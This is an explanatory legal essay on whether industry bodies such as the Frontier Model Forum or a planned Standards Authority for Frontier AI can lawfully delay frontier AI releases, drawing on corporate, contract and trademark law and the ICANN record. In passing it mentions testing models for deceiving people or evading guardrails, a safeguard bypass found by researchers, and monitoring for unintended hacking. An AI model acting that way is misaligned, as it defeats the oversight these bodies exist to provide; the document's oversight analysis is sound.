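# Legal limits on private technical bodies that restrict AI releases

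## Which bodies are these, and what makes a restriction binding?

A private technical body is an organisation outside government that works on technical rules or tests, such as an industry forum, a standards organisation or an accredited evaluator. Its founders usually give it a coordinating mandate, which lets it align methods, share information or publish standards but not command anybody. During 2026 some of the largest American AI developers began proposing that such a body should test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before the public can use them. Some of the proposals would also let the body hold a model back. A release restriction is a decision that a developer may not release or deploy a model, or may do so only on stated conditions. Whether a private body can lawfully impose one depends on its charter, on contract and antitrust law, and on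 how far a government may delegate its own power to private parties.

### The existing bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main safety group. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set it up to coordinate work on frontier AI safety and common standards. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

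Standards organisations have even less power to command anyone. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, a US committee, is drafting a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. In June, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards organisations, published an open invitation to take part, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers can choose whether to follow the resulting framework.

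The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does comparable technical work within the US Department of Commerce. It evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements because it has no statutory power to compel a test, as the unofficial AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* notes.

The federal government can also intervene directly. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, because Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but it disabled both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that by Anthropic's account had no rules or playbook. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing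 it. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that both companies thought the government had overreacted. Much of the industry's later enthusiasm for a testing body seems to come from that month's events.

### The proposals of July 2026

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis began by claiming that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. He proposed that the United States create a Standards Body along the lines of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. His model was the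 Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private SRO for US securities brokers, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes how the proposed body would work. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were published. Models from start-ups and universities that did not meet them would stay exempt. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its guardrails. It would update the tests quarterly at first, and later create secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them. Industry would pay for most of this work, and independent experts would hold a majority on the board.

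The plan has two phases, which differ greatly in law. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow", and a developer would have to pass the assessment to deploy a frontier model in the US market. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough. Most of the legal problem is how "formalisation" would happen and who would enforce it. TechCentral listed enforcement among the points that the plan left unresolved.

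Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power, from its first day, to block a release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) treats the question of who makes the final decision as the main disagreement between the lab chiefs. Amodei's design would avoid most of the legal problems with private gatekeepers, because the agency would be public and get its power from a statute.

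Within days of Hassabis's post, Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was weighing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input and report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what role the SEC would have with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly.

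Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That seems too strong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises a private regulator under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a private organisation that writes and enforces reliability rules for the electricity grid. In each case Congress passed a statute for that industry. The SEC's authority over SROs concerns the securities business, so it doesn't obviously extend to the release date of a language model.

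### How the federal plan stalled

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator but went no further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. A fuller account in Chinese, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. The two explanations are broadly compatible, but both come from one report by the news site The Information, which relied on unnamed sources.

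The administration had its own framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on an August meeting at which officials and the large developers tried to clear up confusion over the rules. In September, a coalition was still asking for the text, arguing that Congress could hardly legislate well without seeing it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

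### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the federal route closed, the three companies continued on their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

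According to 李, the Authority would

- support third-party testing of models before deployment,
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents,
- spell out how the labs should carry out voluntary promises they have already made, and
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job and wanted the Authority to run additional tests, but nobody had worked out how to divide the work. Membership was also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, though a more capable model could bring them in later.

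That last point worries competitors. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. He obviously stands to gain commercially from saying so, but three companies that define which of their rivals need testing have a conflict of interest even if their motives are good.

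As Stan notes, no one has set out the Authority's enforcement powers, which is the important gap for the question of lawful restrictions. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. There is therefore no known charter, and any statement about what the Authority "can" do describes a plan.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces nearly all of it. Each company commits to four layers of control:

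1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and the risk that the model hacks into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes what is wrong;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company remedies the problems.

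The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. One sentence raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord has little legal effect, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification process, and no test of who counts as an independent auditor. None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company a say over when it releases a model. An auditor that finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

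On 3 December officials and the companies met again and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold a first board review of compliance by 31 January. This schedule is more concrete than the September text, but the commitments are still voluntary.

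### Four sources of binding force

If a developer releases a model after a private body has said it must wait, the consequences depend on where the body's authority comes from.

The simplest way to make a restriction binding is by agreement. A developer can join a body and sign a contract that obliges it to follow the body's decisions or face fines or expulsion. The contract binds only those who sign it. The accord is weaker because it is a public promise with no penalty attached, though it may still have some legal effect. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, repeats the suggestion that the FTC could punish a company that breaks such a promise. The FTC would be using its general power to act against deceptive business practices. That power addresses differences between what a company told the public and what it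 did, so it offers little against a developer that promised nothing.

Market pressure can work without a signed agreement, since customers, insurers or cloud providers might insist on a pass from the body before they deal with a model. Hassabis is counting on some of this. He told Axios that being important enough to test is "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, is sceptical. He says that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", and that comparable bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

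Third, a law can adopt the body's standard. If a city council enacts a privately written fire code, a builder who ignores the code breaks the city's law. The European Union's harmonised standards are a softer version. A private standards organisation writes them at the European Commission's request, and a product that complies is presumed to meet EU law. In both cases, public authorities decide whether the private body's text has legal effect, and they punish violations.

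Delegated public power goes furthest, because a law gives the private body itself the authority to decide individual cases or to punish. The usual American example is FINRA, which can discipline brokers subject to SEC review, but even its authority now faces constitutional challenges.

The second phase of the Hassabis framework could fall under either of the last two. If Congress prohibited anyone from deploying a frontier model unless the Commerce Department found that it met a named version of the body's protocol, that would be a law adopting a standard. If the statute instead prohibited deployment until the body itself had passed the model, the body would be exercising public power. US constitutional law treats these arrangements quite differently, though they might feel identical to a developer with a finished model.

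### From publishing a test to barring a release

A body's possible acts can also be put in order of coerciveness, by what a developer loses if it takes no notice.

| Act, mildest first | Cost of ignoring it | Likely source of force |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test method | None | None needed |
| Test a model that the developer submits and report back privately | None, though the developer now knows of the fault | Agreement to share the model |
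| Publish a failing result, or advise a delay | Reputation, perhaps sales | Market pressure |
| Refuse or withdraw a certificate | Customers who insist on one | Market pressure |
| Order a member to delay | A fine or expulsion | Agreement |
| Organise members to slow down together, or to stop dealing with a developer that refuses | Suppliers, partners, possibly the market | Agreement among competitors |
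| Bar anyone from releasing a model | Legal penalties | Delegated public power |

The order is rough, and the certificate's place in it is the least fixed. Refusing a certificate is a mild restriction as long as nobody needs one, but once a statute makes it a condition of sale, the same refusal amounts to a ban and belongs in the bottom row.

Most of what the press has reported about the Standards Authority falls near the top of the table. Its plan includes certificates for auditors but doesn't mention any for models. Hassabis's proposal covers almost the full range, with his voluntary review in the second row, his coordinated slowdown in the sixth, and his condition of US deployment in the last.

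### Ultra vires and delegation

Lawyers call an act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", when a body's charter or governing statute does not authorise it. A corporation exists for the purposes in its founding documents, and its directors and committees have the powers that those documents and general corporate law give them. If a chess federation's charter confines it to organising tournaments, a board vote to open a bank is ultra vires, even if opening a bank would be a good idea.

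Delegation is the transfer of a power from the authority that holds it to someone else. In US law, the private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a legislature or agency may not delegate public power to a private party without supervision. This supervision usually comes from a supervising agency, a government agency that approves, changes or reverses the private body's decisions. A court applying the doctrine looks at what the government did and has little reason to read the private body's charter.

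The ultra vires and unconstitutional delegation objections are easy to confuse because both end with the claim that the body "had no authority". An ultra vires objection is about whether the body has the power under its own rules, while a delegation objection is about whether anyone could have given it that power. Members can fix an ultra vires problem by amending the charter, perhaps quickly, but no charter amendment will fix an unconstitutional delegation. Equally, even a perfectly drafted statute does not help a body whose own charter forbids it to act. A body that acts within its charter and only towards members who have consented may need no delegation at all, because the power it uses is contractual rather than public.

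### The hold order

In a hypothetical case, several competing developers set up a nonprofit body in the United States. Under its charter, its only purpose is to harmonise how the industry tests frontier models. Members pay dues, sit on its technical committees and agree to submit models for comparison. Neither the charter nor the membership agreement mentions release dates. No statute refers to the body, and no agency supervises it.

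A member submits a new model a few weeks before launch. The body runs its cyber test, which measures how far the model can break into computer systems without help, and the technical committee votes that the model fails. This is ordinary work for such a body, but the committee then orders the developer to delay the release for 60 days (the "hold order").

In a second version, the developer is not a member and never signed anything. The committee tested its model through a preview open to customers. The vote and the order are the same.

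The member has a contract with the body, but it contains no clause on delay, and the non-member has no legal relationship with the body at all. Both would feel some market pressure if the failing result became public, and either might wait for that reason or because the committee is right about the danger. But 60 days is twice the longest review period in Hassabis's voluntary phase, and a developer's rivals on the committee can keep selling while it waits.

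## Can a body act beyond the purposes in its charter?

In practice it often can, because modern corporate law usually lets an unauthorised act stand unless one of the few people entitled to challenge it does so in court. Courts used to treat such acts as void, and the tests they developed to identify them still help to distinguish a testing body's ordinary work from an order to delay a model.

### The strict rule and incidental powers

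The classic case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). The company's founding document allowed it to make and sell railway carriages, and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to build it. When the company backed out, Riche sued for breach of contract and lost. The House of Lords read "general contractors" as covering only contracts connected with mechanical engineering. Building a railway was therefore outside the company's purposes, so the contract was void, and even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid.

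The rule protected investors and lenders, who could put money into a carriage maker without worrying that the company would spend it on a Belgian railway. Riche bore the loss because the law assumed that anyone dealing with a company had read its public documents, though hardly anybody did.

Five years later, in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway*, the Lords softened the rule. The Great Eastern had agreed to hire out locomotives and carriages to a neighbouring line, and the Attorney General sought an injunction because no statute authorised it to hire out trains as a general business. The Lords refused, and Lord Selborne said courts should allow whatever is fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" what a company may do, unless the legislature has expressly prohibited it. A railway may therefore hire out spare engines, but presumably may not start an unrelated business such as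 banking.

Unincorporated associations have a similar limit, based on contract. Such an association has no legal existence apart from its members, so its rulebook works as a contract among them, and any member can ask a court to enforce it against the others. Registered trade unions fell between corporations and unincorporated associations. In *Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants v Osborne* (1910), a branch secretary objected to funding Labour members of Parliament, and the House of Lords stopped his union's political levy because the trade union statutes did not include politics among a union's purposes. Parliament had to pass a new Act in 1913 to let unions fund politics.

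### The modern retreat

American corporations began with similarly tight limits. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* describes how state legislatures originally passed a separate law for each new corporation that set out its powers and responsibilities. According to Open Casebook, early law treated corporate gifts to charity as ultra vires, and boards could safely make them only after a series of changes in statutes and case law.

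Two developments since then have greatly weakened the doctrine. First, company founders stopped writing narrow purposes. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, lets a corporation adopt as its purpose any lawful act or activity for which corporations may organise, and a corporation with that clause can rarely act beyond its purposes. Second, legislatures stopped allowing deals to be undone just because a company had exceeded its powers. Under the Texas provision in Texas Public Law's *Ultra Vires Acts*, an act is not invalid merely because it goes beyond the purposes in a corporation's certificate. The United Kingdom, where the strict rule began, has a similar provision in its Companies Act 2006.

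The weakening of the ultra vires doctrine mostly protects outsiders, such as Riche, who deal with a corporation. Insiders can still object in some ways, which Delaware's statute sets out fairly precisely.

### Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law

Section 124, as Justia's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (2012) reproduces it from that year's code, provides that no act of a corporation is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. The lack of power may still be raised in three kinds of proceeding.

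- A stockholder can sue the corporation for an injunction against the unauthorised act. If the act would carry out a contract, the court may set the contract aside where that is fair and all the contracting parties are before it. It can compensate them for losses but not for the profits they expected to make.
- The corporation can sue its current or former directors and officers for the loss that their unauthorised act caused. A receiver can bring this claim for it, and so can stockholders in a representative suit.
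- The state's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve the corporation or to stop it from conducting unauthorised business.

The second and third of these were still in the code in January 2026, according to FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*.

Most industry bodies have members rather than stockholders. Delaware calls them nonstock corporations, and section 114 (listed in Omnilex's *Title 8 — Corporations* as "Application of chapter to nonstock corporations") generally applies the rules for stockholders to their members. A member of a Delaware testing body can therefore seek the injunction.

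The timing of a challenge matters a great deal. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a shareholder in the technology contractor SRA claimed that a merger had breached SRA's charter. The Court of Chancery ruled that section 124 protected the merger because the shareholder had not sued to enjoin it. The court did let the shareholder proceed with its claim that the directors had breached their duties by approving the merger.

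A commentator at Widener Law was surprised by the ruling, having always understood section 124 to cover only ultra vires claims. Every Delaware corporation has the power to merge, and the complaint was that this merger broke a particular charter term. If the court was right, section 124 also protects charter breaches that have nothing to do with corporate capacity, which makes it even more important to sue early.

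### Why the limit survives in nonprofits

A nonprofit, like a business, can avoid the limit by stating its purposes broadly. The bylaws of Mplify (2025), a California industry alliance, state its general purpose as "any lawful act or activity" for which a nonprofit of its type may organise, so it would be difficult to argue that Mplify had exceeded its purposes. Many nonprofits have narrower purposes, however, and these tend to stay narrow for a few reasons.

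One constraint is tax law. A charity exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code must have founding documents that limit it to exempt purposes, so it can't simply adopt the catch-all clause. Trade associations use section 501(c)(6), which is looser but requires them to promote a common business interest and work to improve conditions across a line of business, rather than perform particular services for individual members. A good-faith order to hold back a dangerous model probably fits that description, but an order whose real effect was to give the other members a two-month lead would fit it badly. If a body breaks the rules of either section, the tax authority can revoke its exemption but can't lift the order, and the delayed developer generally has no right to make the authority act.

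Charities also answer to state attorneys general, who can go to court when a charity uses its assets for the wrong purposes. Companies may also have joined a body because its remit was limited. A developer that lets competitors examine its unreleased model would reasonably want to know that those competitors can't then vote to block the release.

Bylaws can separately limit who may act for the body. If they give a power to the board but not to a technical committee, the committee's order can be invalid even if the purpose clause covers it. Lawyers usually call this a lack of authority rather than a lack of capacity. In Delaware, a member can ask the Court of Chancery to interpret the certificate or bylaws.

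### Testing the hold order against the Frontier Model Forum's purposes

The Frontier Model Forum is the real organisation closest to the invented testing body. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit established in 2023. Its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

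Each of the Forum's voting members appoints one director, and the members form a single class, according to its tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq republishes. The return also lists the Forum as a Delaware corporation, so Section 124 would govern a dispute about its powers. A court would start with the Forum's certificate of incorporation, which may state broader purposes than the mandates on its website.

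The Forum's mandates use the verbs "identify", "support", "advance" and "facilitate", none of which suggests a power to give orders. Running a cyber test and telling the developer the result would fall within its science and standards work. Publishing the failure or advising a delay is probably incidental to that work. Issuing the hold order would be harder to defend, because the Forum could finish all of its authorised work without it.

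A lawyer for the Forum could reply that the mission page also describes an aim to "ensure the most advanced AI systems remain safe and secure", and that an earlier page, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, called the Forum a vehicle for cross-organisational "discussions and actions". The lawyer could add that Delaware gives corporations powers that are "necessary or convenient" to their purposes, which is broader than Lord Selborne's wording. A power to act on test results is perhaps "convenient", since tests are of little use if everyone ignores the results.

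That argument goes too far, because it would make every standards organisation a regulator of whatever it measures. The order would probably fail under the invented body's charter, whose only purpose is to harmonise tests. The result is harder to predict under the Forum's broader wording.

Even if the order is ultra vires, only some of the people it affects can use that fact.

| Who objects | What section 124 offers | The catch |
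|---|---|---|
| The member under the order | An injunction | It has to sue while the 60 days are still running |
| Another member | The same injunction | It may be happy to see a rival wait |
| The body itself, or members suing for it | Damages from the directors or officers responsible | The money goes to the body, not the delayed developer |
| Delaware's attorney general | An injunction or dissolution | The decision to sue is the attorney general's alone |
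| The non-member | Nothing | It has no need of section 124 to ignore the order |

If a member waits out the 60 days and then sues, there is little left for a court to enjoin. The member would need some other claim, such as breach of the membership agreement, to recover its lost sales.

A body that lacks the necessary purpose could fairly easily add it by amending its charter. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of a nonstock corporation's governing body can amend the certificate, unless the certificate also requires a vote of the members. At the Forum, whose voting members each appoint a director, a few companies could presumably agree on the amendment quickly. The committee would then have to reissue its order under the new text. But a new purpose clause would not add a promise to the membership agreement. The member would still have agreed only to submit models for comparison, and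 the non-member's position would not change.

### ICANN's mission limit

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has spent years arguing over how far its stated purposes limit what it can do. It is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. Companies called registries run endings such as .org under contracts with ICANN, and retailers called registrars sell the individual names. Ordinary users can reach an ending only if it is listed in the central directory, known as the root zone. ICANN's coordinating role therefore gives it control over access, which tempts people to ask it to use that control on their behalf.

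ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state that "ICANN shall not act outside its Mission." They also bar it from regulating services that use internet names, or the content those services carry, beyond the express scope of the mission. They clarify that ICANN holds no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority".

The same article lets ICANN negotiate and enforce agreements, including public interest commitments, "in service of its Mission". Nobody can challenge the registry contracts in force on 1 October 2016, when US government oversight of ICANN ended, on the ground that their terms exceed the mission. The same protection covers renewals and later contracts on materially the same form. Domain Incite reported that noncommercial internet users regard the mission limits as a critical part of the reforms that made the end of US oversight possible.

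Outsiders can enforce the limit too. Anyone directly harmed by an alleged breach can start an independent review, in which three arbitrators examine afresh whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws. California law, like Delaware's, restricts who may raise an ultra vires objection, but ICANN waives any defence based on that restriction in these reviews. A developer facing a hold order from a body with ICANN's bylaws could probably bring a case even as a non-member.

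### What independent review achieved for Namecheap

Until 2019, the contracts for .org and .info capped wholesale price increases at 10% a year. ICANN dropped the caps when it renewed the contracts, and Namecheap, a registrar, started an independent review in February 2020. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution panel issued its *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* on 23 December 2022.

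Namecheap partly won its case. The panel found that ICANN had not made the decision openly and transparently, that its staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board, and that it had skipped procedures meant to protect the global public interest. However, in its brief for a second case, ICANN (2024) quotes the panel as calling these breaches "procedural rather than substantive in nature". The panel did not decide that the caps should have stayed. It also concluded that it could declare a breach but could only recommend a remedy.

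ICANN paid Namecheap $58,750 in costs, commissioned an economist's report and kept the contracts as they were. Namecheap (2024) complained that ICANN never tried to remedy the breaches. A board committee advised maintaining both contracts without price controls (ICANN, November 2024).

Namecheap also sued in Los Angeles. According to Domain Incite, the court upheld the panel's findings in February 2025 but declined that summer to make ICANN enter price talks, because ICANN had considered the recommendations and there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Namecheap ended its second review that November. By then the wholesale price of .info had risen from $10.84 to $19, while the price of .org had not risen.

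This record is discouraging for anyone relying on a charter limit to undo a decision quickly. Getting a declaration took nearly three years, but a model developer would care about the first 60 days. ICANN's bylaws provide for an emergency panelist who can grant interim relief, which would matter more to that developer than the final ruling.

### Russia, .org and content commitments

In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused, replying that ICANN's mission did not include punitive action against parts of the internet, whatever the provocation, and that "we have no sanction-levying authority". Although ICANN controlled the relevant systems, it treated its lack of a mandate as decisive. Refusing also made practical sense, since disconnecting one country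 would give every other country a reason to want a different coordinator.

In 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and on 30 April 2020 its board did, citing among other things the deal's $360 million of debt and the change from a nonprofit owner to a commercial one. The sale then collapsed. The Internet Society complained that ICANN was acting as a regulator, a role it said ICANN was never supposed to have.

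ICANN blocked a billion-dollar transaction without any delegated public power, because the registry had signed a contract that gave ICANN a veto. This is the closest ICANN has come to issuing a hold order, and it depended on a contract clause that the hypothetical testing body doesn't have.

ICANN faced a harder problem when it prepared to accept applications for new domain endings, because some applicants might promise in their registry contracts to restrict what websites under their ending could contain, and ICANN would then have to enforce those promises. Domain Incite's *ICANN: We will NOT police content* describes concern that such commitments would be unenforceable and would involve ICANN in litigation. As a compromise, ICANN suggested enforcing a commitment only after an agreed outside auditor or monitor had found a breach.

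ICANN's constituencies split over whether its contracts should include content commitments. Registries and registrars wanted none. Intellectual property owners took the opposite view, and Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* quotes their argument that imposing rules on a registry differs from enforcing rules the registry has volunteered for. It's a decent argument, and the bylaws' provision for public interest commitments supports it. Noncommercial users threatened to sue over any dilution of ICANN's mission.

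In June 2024 ICANN's board decided to exclude commitments that restrict content from the next round of contracts, turning down a power that some registries might have given it voluntarily. This suggests that a member's consent may not be enough to let a testing body act beyond its charter. If the charter limits the body to harmonising tests but a membership agreement includes a hold clause, another member could still object that the body has no authority to enforce that clause.

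ICANN's board also could not have rewritten the mission on its own. ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a discussion draft, distinguishes standard bylaw amendments from fundamental ones. The mission is a fundamental bylaw, so changing it requires approval from the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups exercise their legal powers. In 2024 the board had to abandon a broad amendment that would have let it exempt some programmes from its review procedures, after most of those groups opposed the change. The founders of a testing body could entrench its purposes in the same way if they wanted a limit that a few large members can't remove.

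### The World Health Organization and nuclear weapons

Intergovernmental organisations face a similar rule. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A specialised UN agency may request an advisory opinion only on legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict* (1996), the court held by 11 votes to 3 that the question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities, and declined to answer it.

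The court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare for them. But those effects are the same whether or not using the weapon is lawful, so the WHO did not need an answer about legality to do its work. International organisations have the powers that states give them for particular common purposes, and any further powers those purposes necessarily imply. The WHO's purpose was public health, and the UN had other organs for questions about the use of force. On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

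The ICJ's reasoning carries over quite well to a testing body. A cyber test measures the same capability whether or not the developer may release the model, so a body can harmonise such tests without deciding on releases. If anything, the WHO had the stronger case, because it only wanted a legal opinion and was not trying to give anyone orders. However, the ICJ's opinion interprets treaties and would not bind an American court reading a corporate charter.

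### Capacity is not authority over outsiders

Section 124 prevents the hold order from being invalid for lack of corporate power, but it does not make the order binding. A corporation whose charter lets it do anything lawful has the capacity to sign contracts, publish warnings and send demands to third parties, but the third parties have no duty to obey those demands.

Expressly listing a power to suspend model releases in a charter does not give the body that power over other companies. Founders can give their corporation only the powers that are theirs to give, and five AI companies have no right to decide when a sixth may release its model.

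So the non-member in the hypothetical case can release its model on the planned date without proving that the body acted ultra vires. The member is in a similar position as long as its agreement contains no promise to wait. If it had made that promise, the obligation would come from the agreement it signed, though a broad purpose clause would help the body enforce it.

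## Can a body bind developers by agreement alone?

A body can bind developers by agreement alone if they have promised to obey it. It can also put pressure on developers that haven't promised this, if the companies they depend on agree to act on its decisions. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects industry self-regulation to become one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term. He says private organisations can impose meaningful sanctions through membership, certification and access to markets. Each of these rests on a different contract.

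### Membership rules

British racing shows that a private body can control a sport through rules that its members accept by contract. No statute gave the Jockey Club its control over horse racing. 5RB's *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* explains that the club kept control by issuing licences and permits, which were contracts. Greyhound racing worked similarly. Under the rule in *Law v National Greyhound Racing Club Limited* (1983), licence holders were treated as having read the rules and accepted that club's jurisdiction.

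A body can usually fine, suspend or expel members who have agreed to its rules. It needs a court to collect an unpaid fine, but it can expel a member itself. The effect of expulsion depends on how much the member needs to belong. A trainer expelled by the Jockey Club could not work in British racing, but an AI developer expelled from a testing body could still release its model.

A non-member has made no such contract, so the rules do not bind it.

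### Certification marks

A certification mark is a registered trademark that its owner lets others put on products that meet a standard, like the UL mark on electrical goods. A testing body could license a mark for AI models and require licensees to obey its hold orders. If a developer ignored an order, the body could withdraw the mark. A developer that kept displaying the mark would infringe the trademark, and a court could award damages and order the developer to stop using it.

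That injunction would stop the developer from using the mark on the model, but not from selling the model. A non-member that never uses the mark has nothing to lose unless its customers insist on one.

US trademark law also restricts the owner of a certification mark. A body can lose its registration if it sells the kind of product it certifies, or if it discriminates by refusing the mark to a product that meets its standard. A body set up as a separate nonprofit probably avoids the first problem, even if all its members sell models. The ban on discrimination matters more here, because a committee that withheld the mark from a model that had passed the published test would risk losing the registration.

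### Terms in other companies' contracts

A cloud provider's contract could allow it to host a frontier model only after the body had approved it. An insurer could refuse to cover losses from a model released during a hold, and a large customer could make the body's approval a condition of purchase. The developer would then risk losing its hosting, its insurance or the sale, and it might owe damages for breaking the contract.

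The payment card industry already binds shops to a security standard through a chain of agreements. A council founded by the card networks writes the standard, the networks impose it on banks, and the banks impose it on shops. A shop that ignores the standard can face charges or lose the ability to take cards, even if it has never dealt with the council.

Cloud hosting terms are the most promising way for a private body to reach non-members, but the body doesn't fully control them. The developer owes its duty to the cloud provider, which can waive the condition if it wants to keep the customer. The body generally can't sue unless the contract gives it that right. A developer with its own data centres wouldn't be subject to hosting terms. Since Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out computing power and build models, an agreement among them to turn away a rival would raise antitrust problems.

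### What the agreement would need to say

A court would be very unlikely to find a duty to delay a release hidden in the hypothetical member's promise to submit models for comparison. A membership agreement that supported the hold order would need to settle

- who can order a delay, and whether the developer's competitors can vote on it,
- which test result justifies one,
- how long a delay can last and whether the body can renew it,
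- what counts as a release (a limited preview, for instance, or internal use),
- how quickly the developer can appeal, and
- what the developer owes if it disobeys or resigns.

Many membership agreements also bind members to whatever rules the board adopts later. A body might rely on such a clause to introduce hold orders after everyone has joined. That seems risky if the body's stated purpose is to harmonise tests, because a member could reasonably argue that it agreed only to future testing rules.

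### Would a court order the delay?

Courts in the United States and England normally award damages for breach of contract. Here the damages might be close to zero, because the body loses no money when a member releases a model early. The agreement could fix a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the expected or actual loss. They would probably treat a $500 million charge meant purely to deter developers as an unenforceable penalty. English courts have been more lenient since 2015, and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

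Courts are more willing to grant an injunction when money is a poor substitute, so the weakness of damages helps the body. It also helps that the member would have promised *not* to do something. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the soprano Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre and then signed with a rival. The court stopped her from singing for the rival, though it could not make her sing for Lumley. Similarly, a judge can forbid a release without supervising any engineering work.

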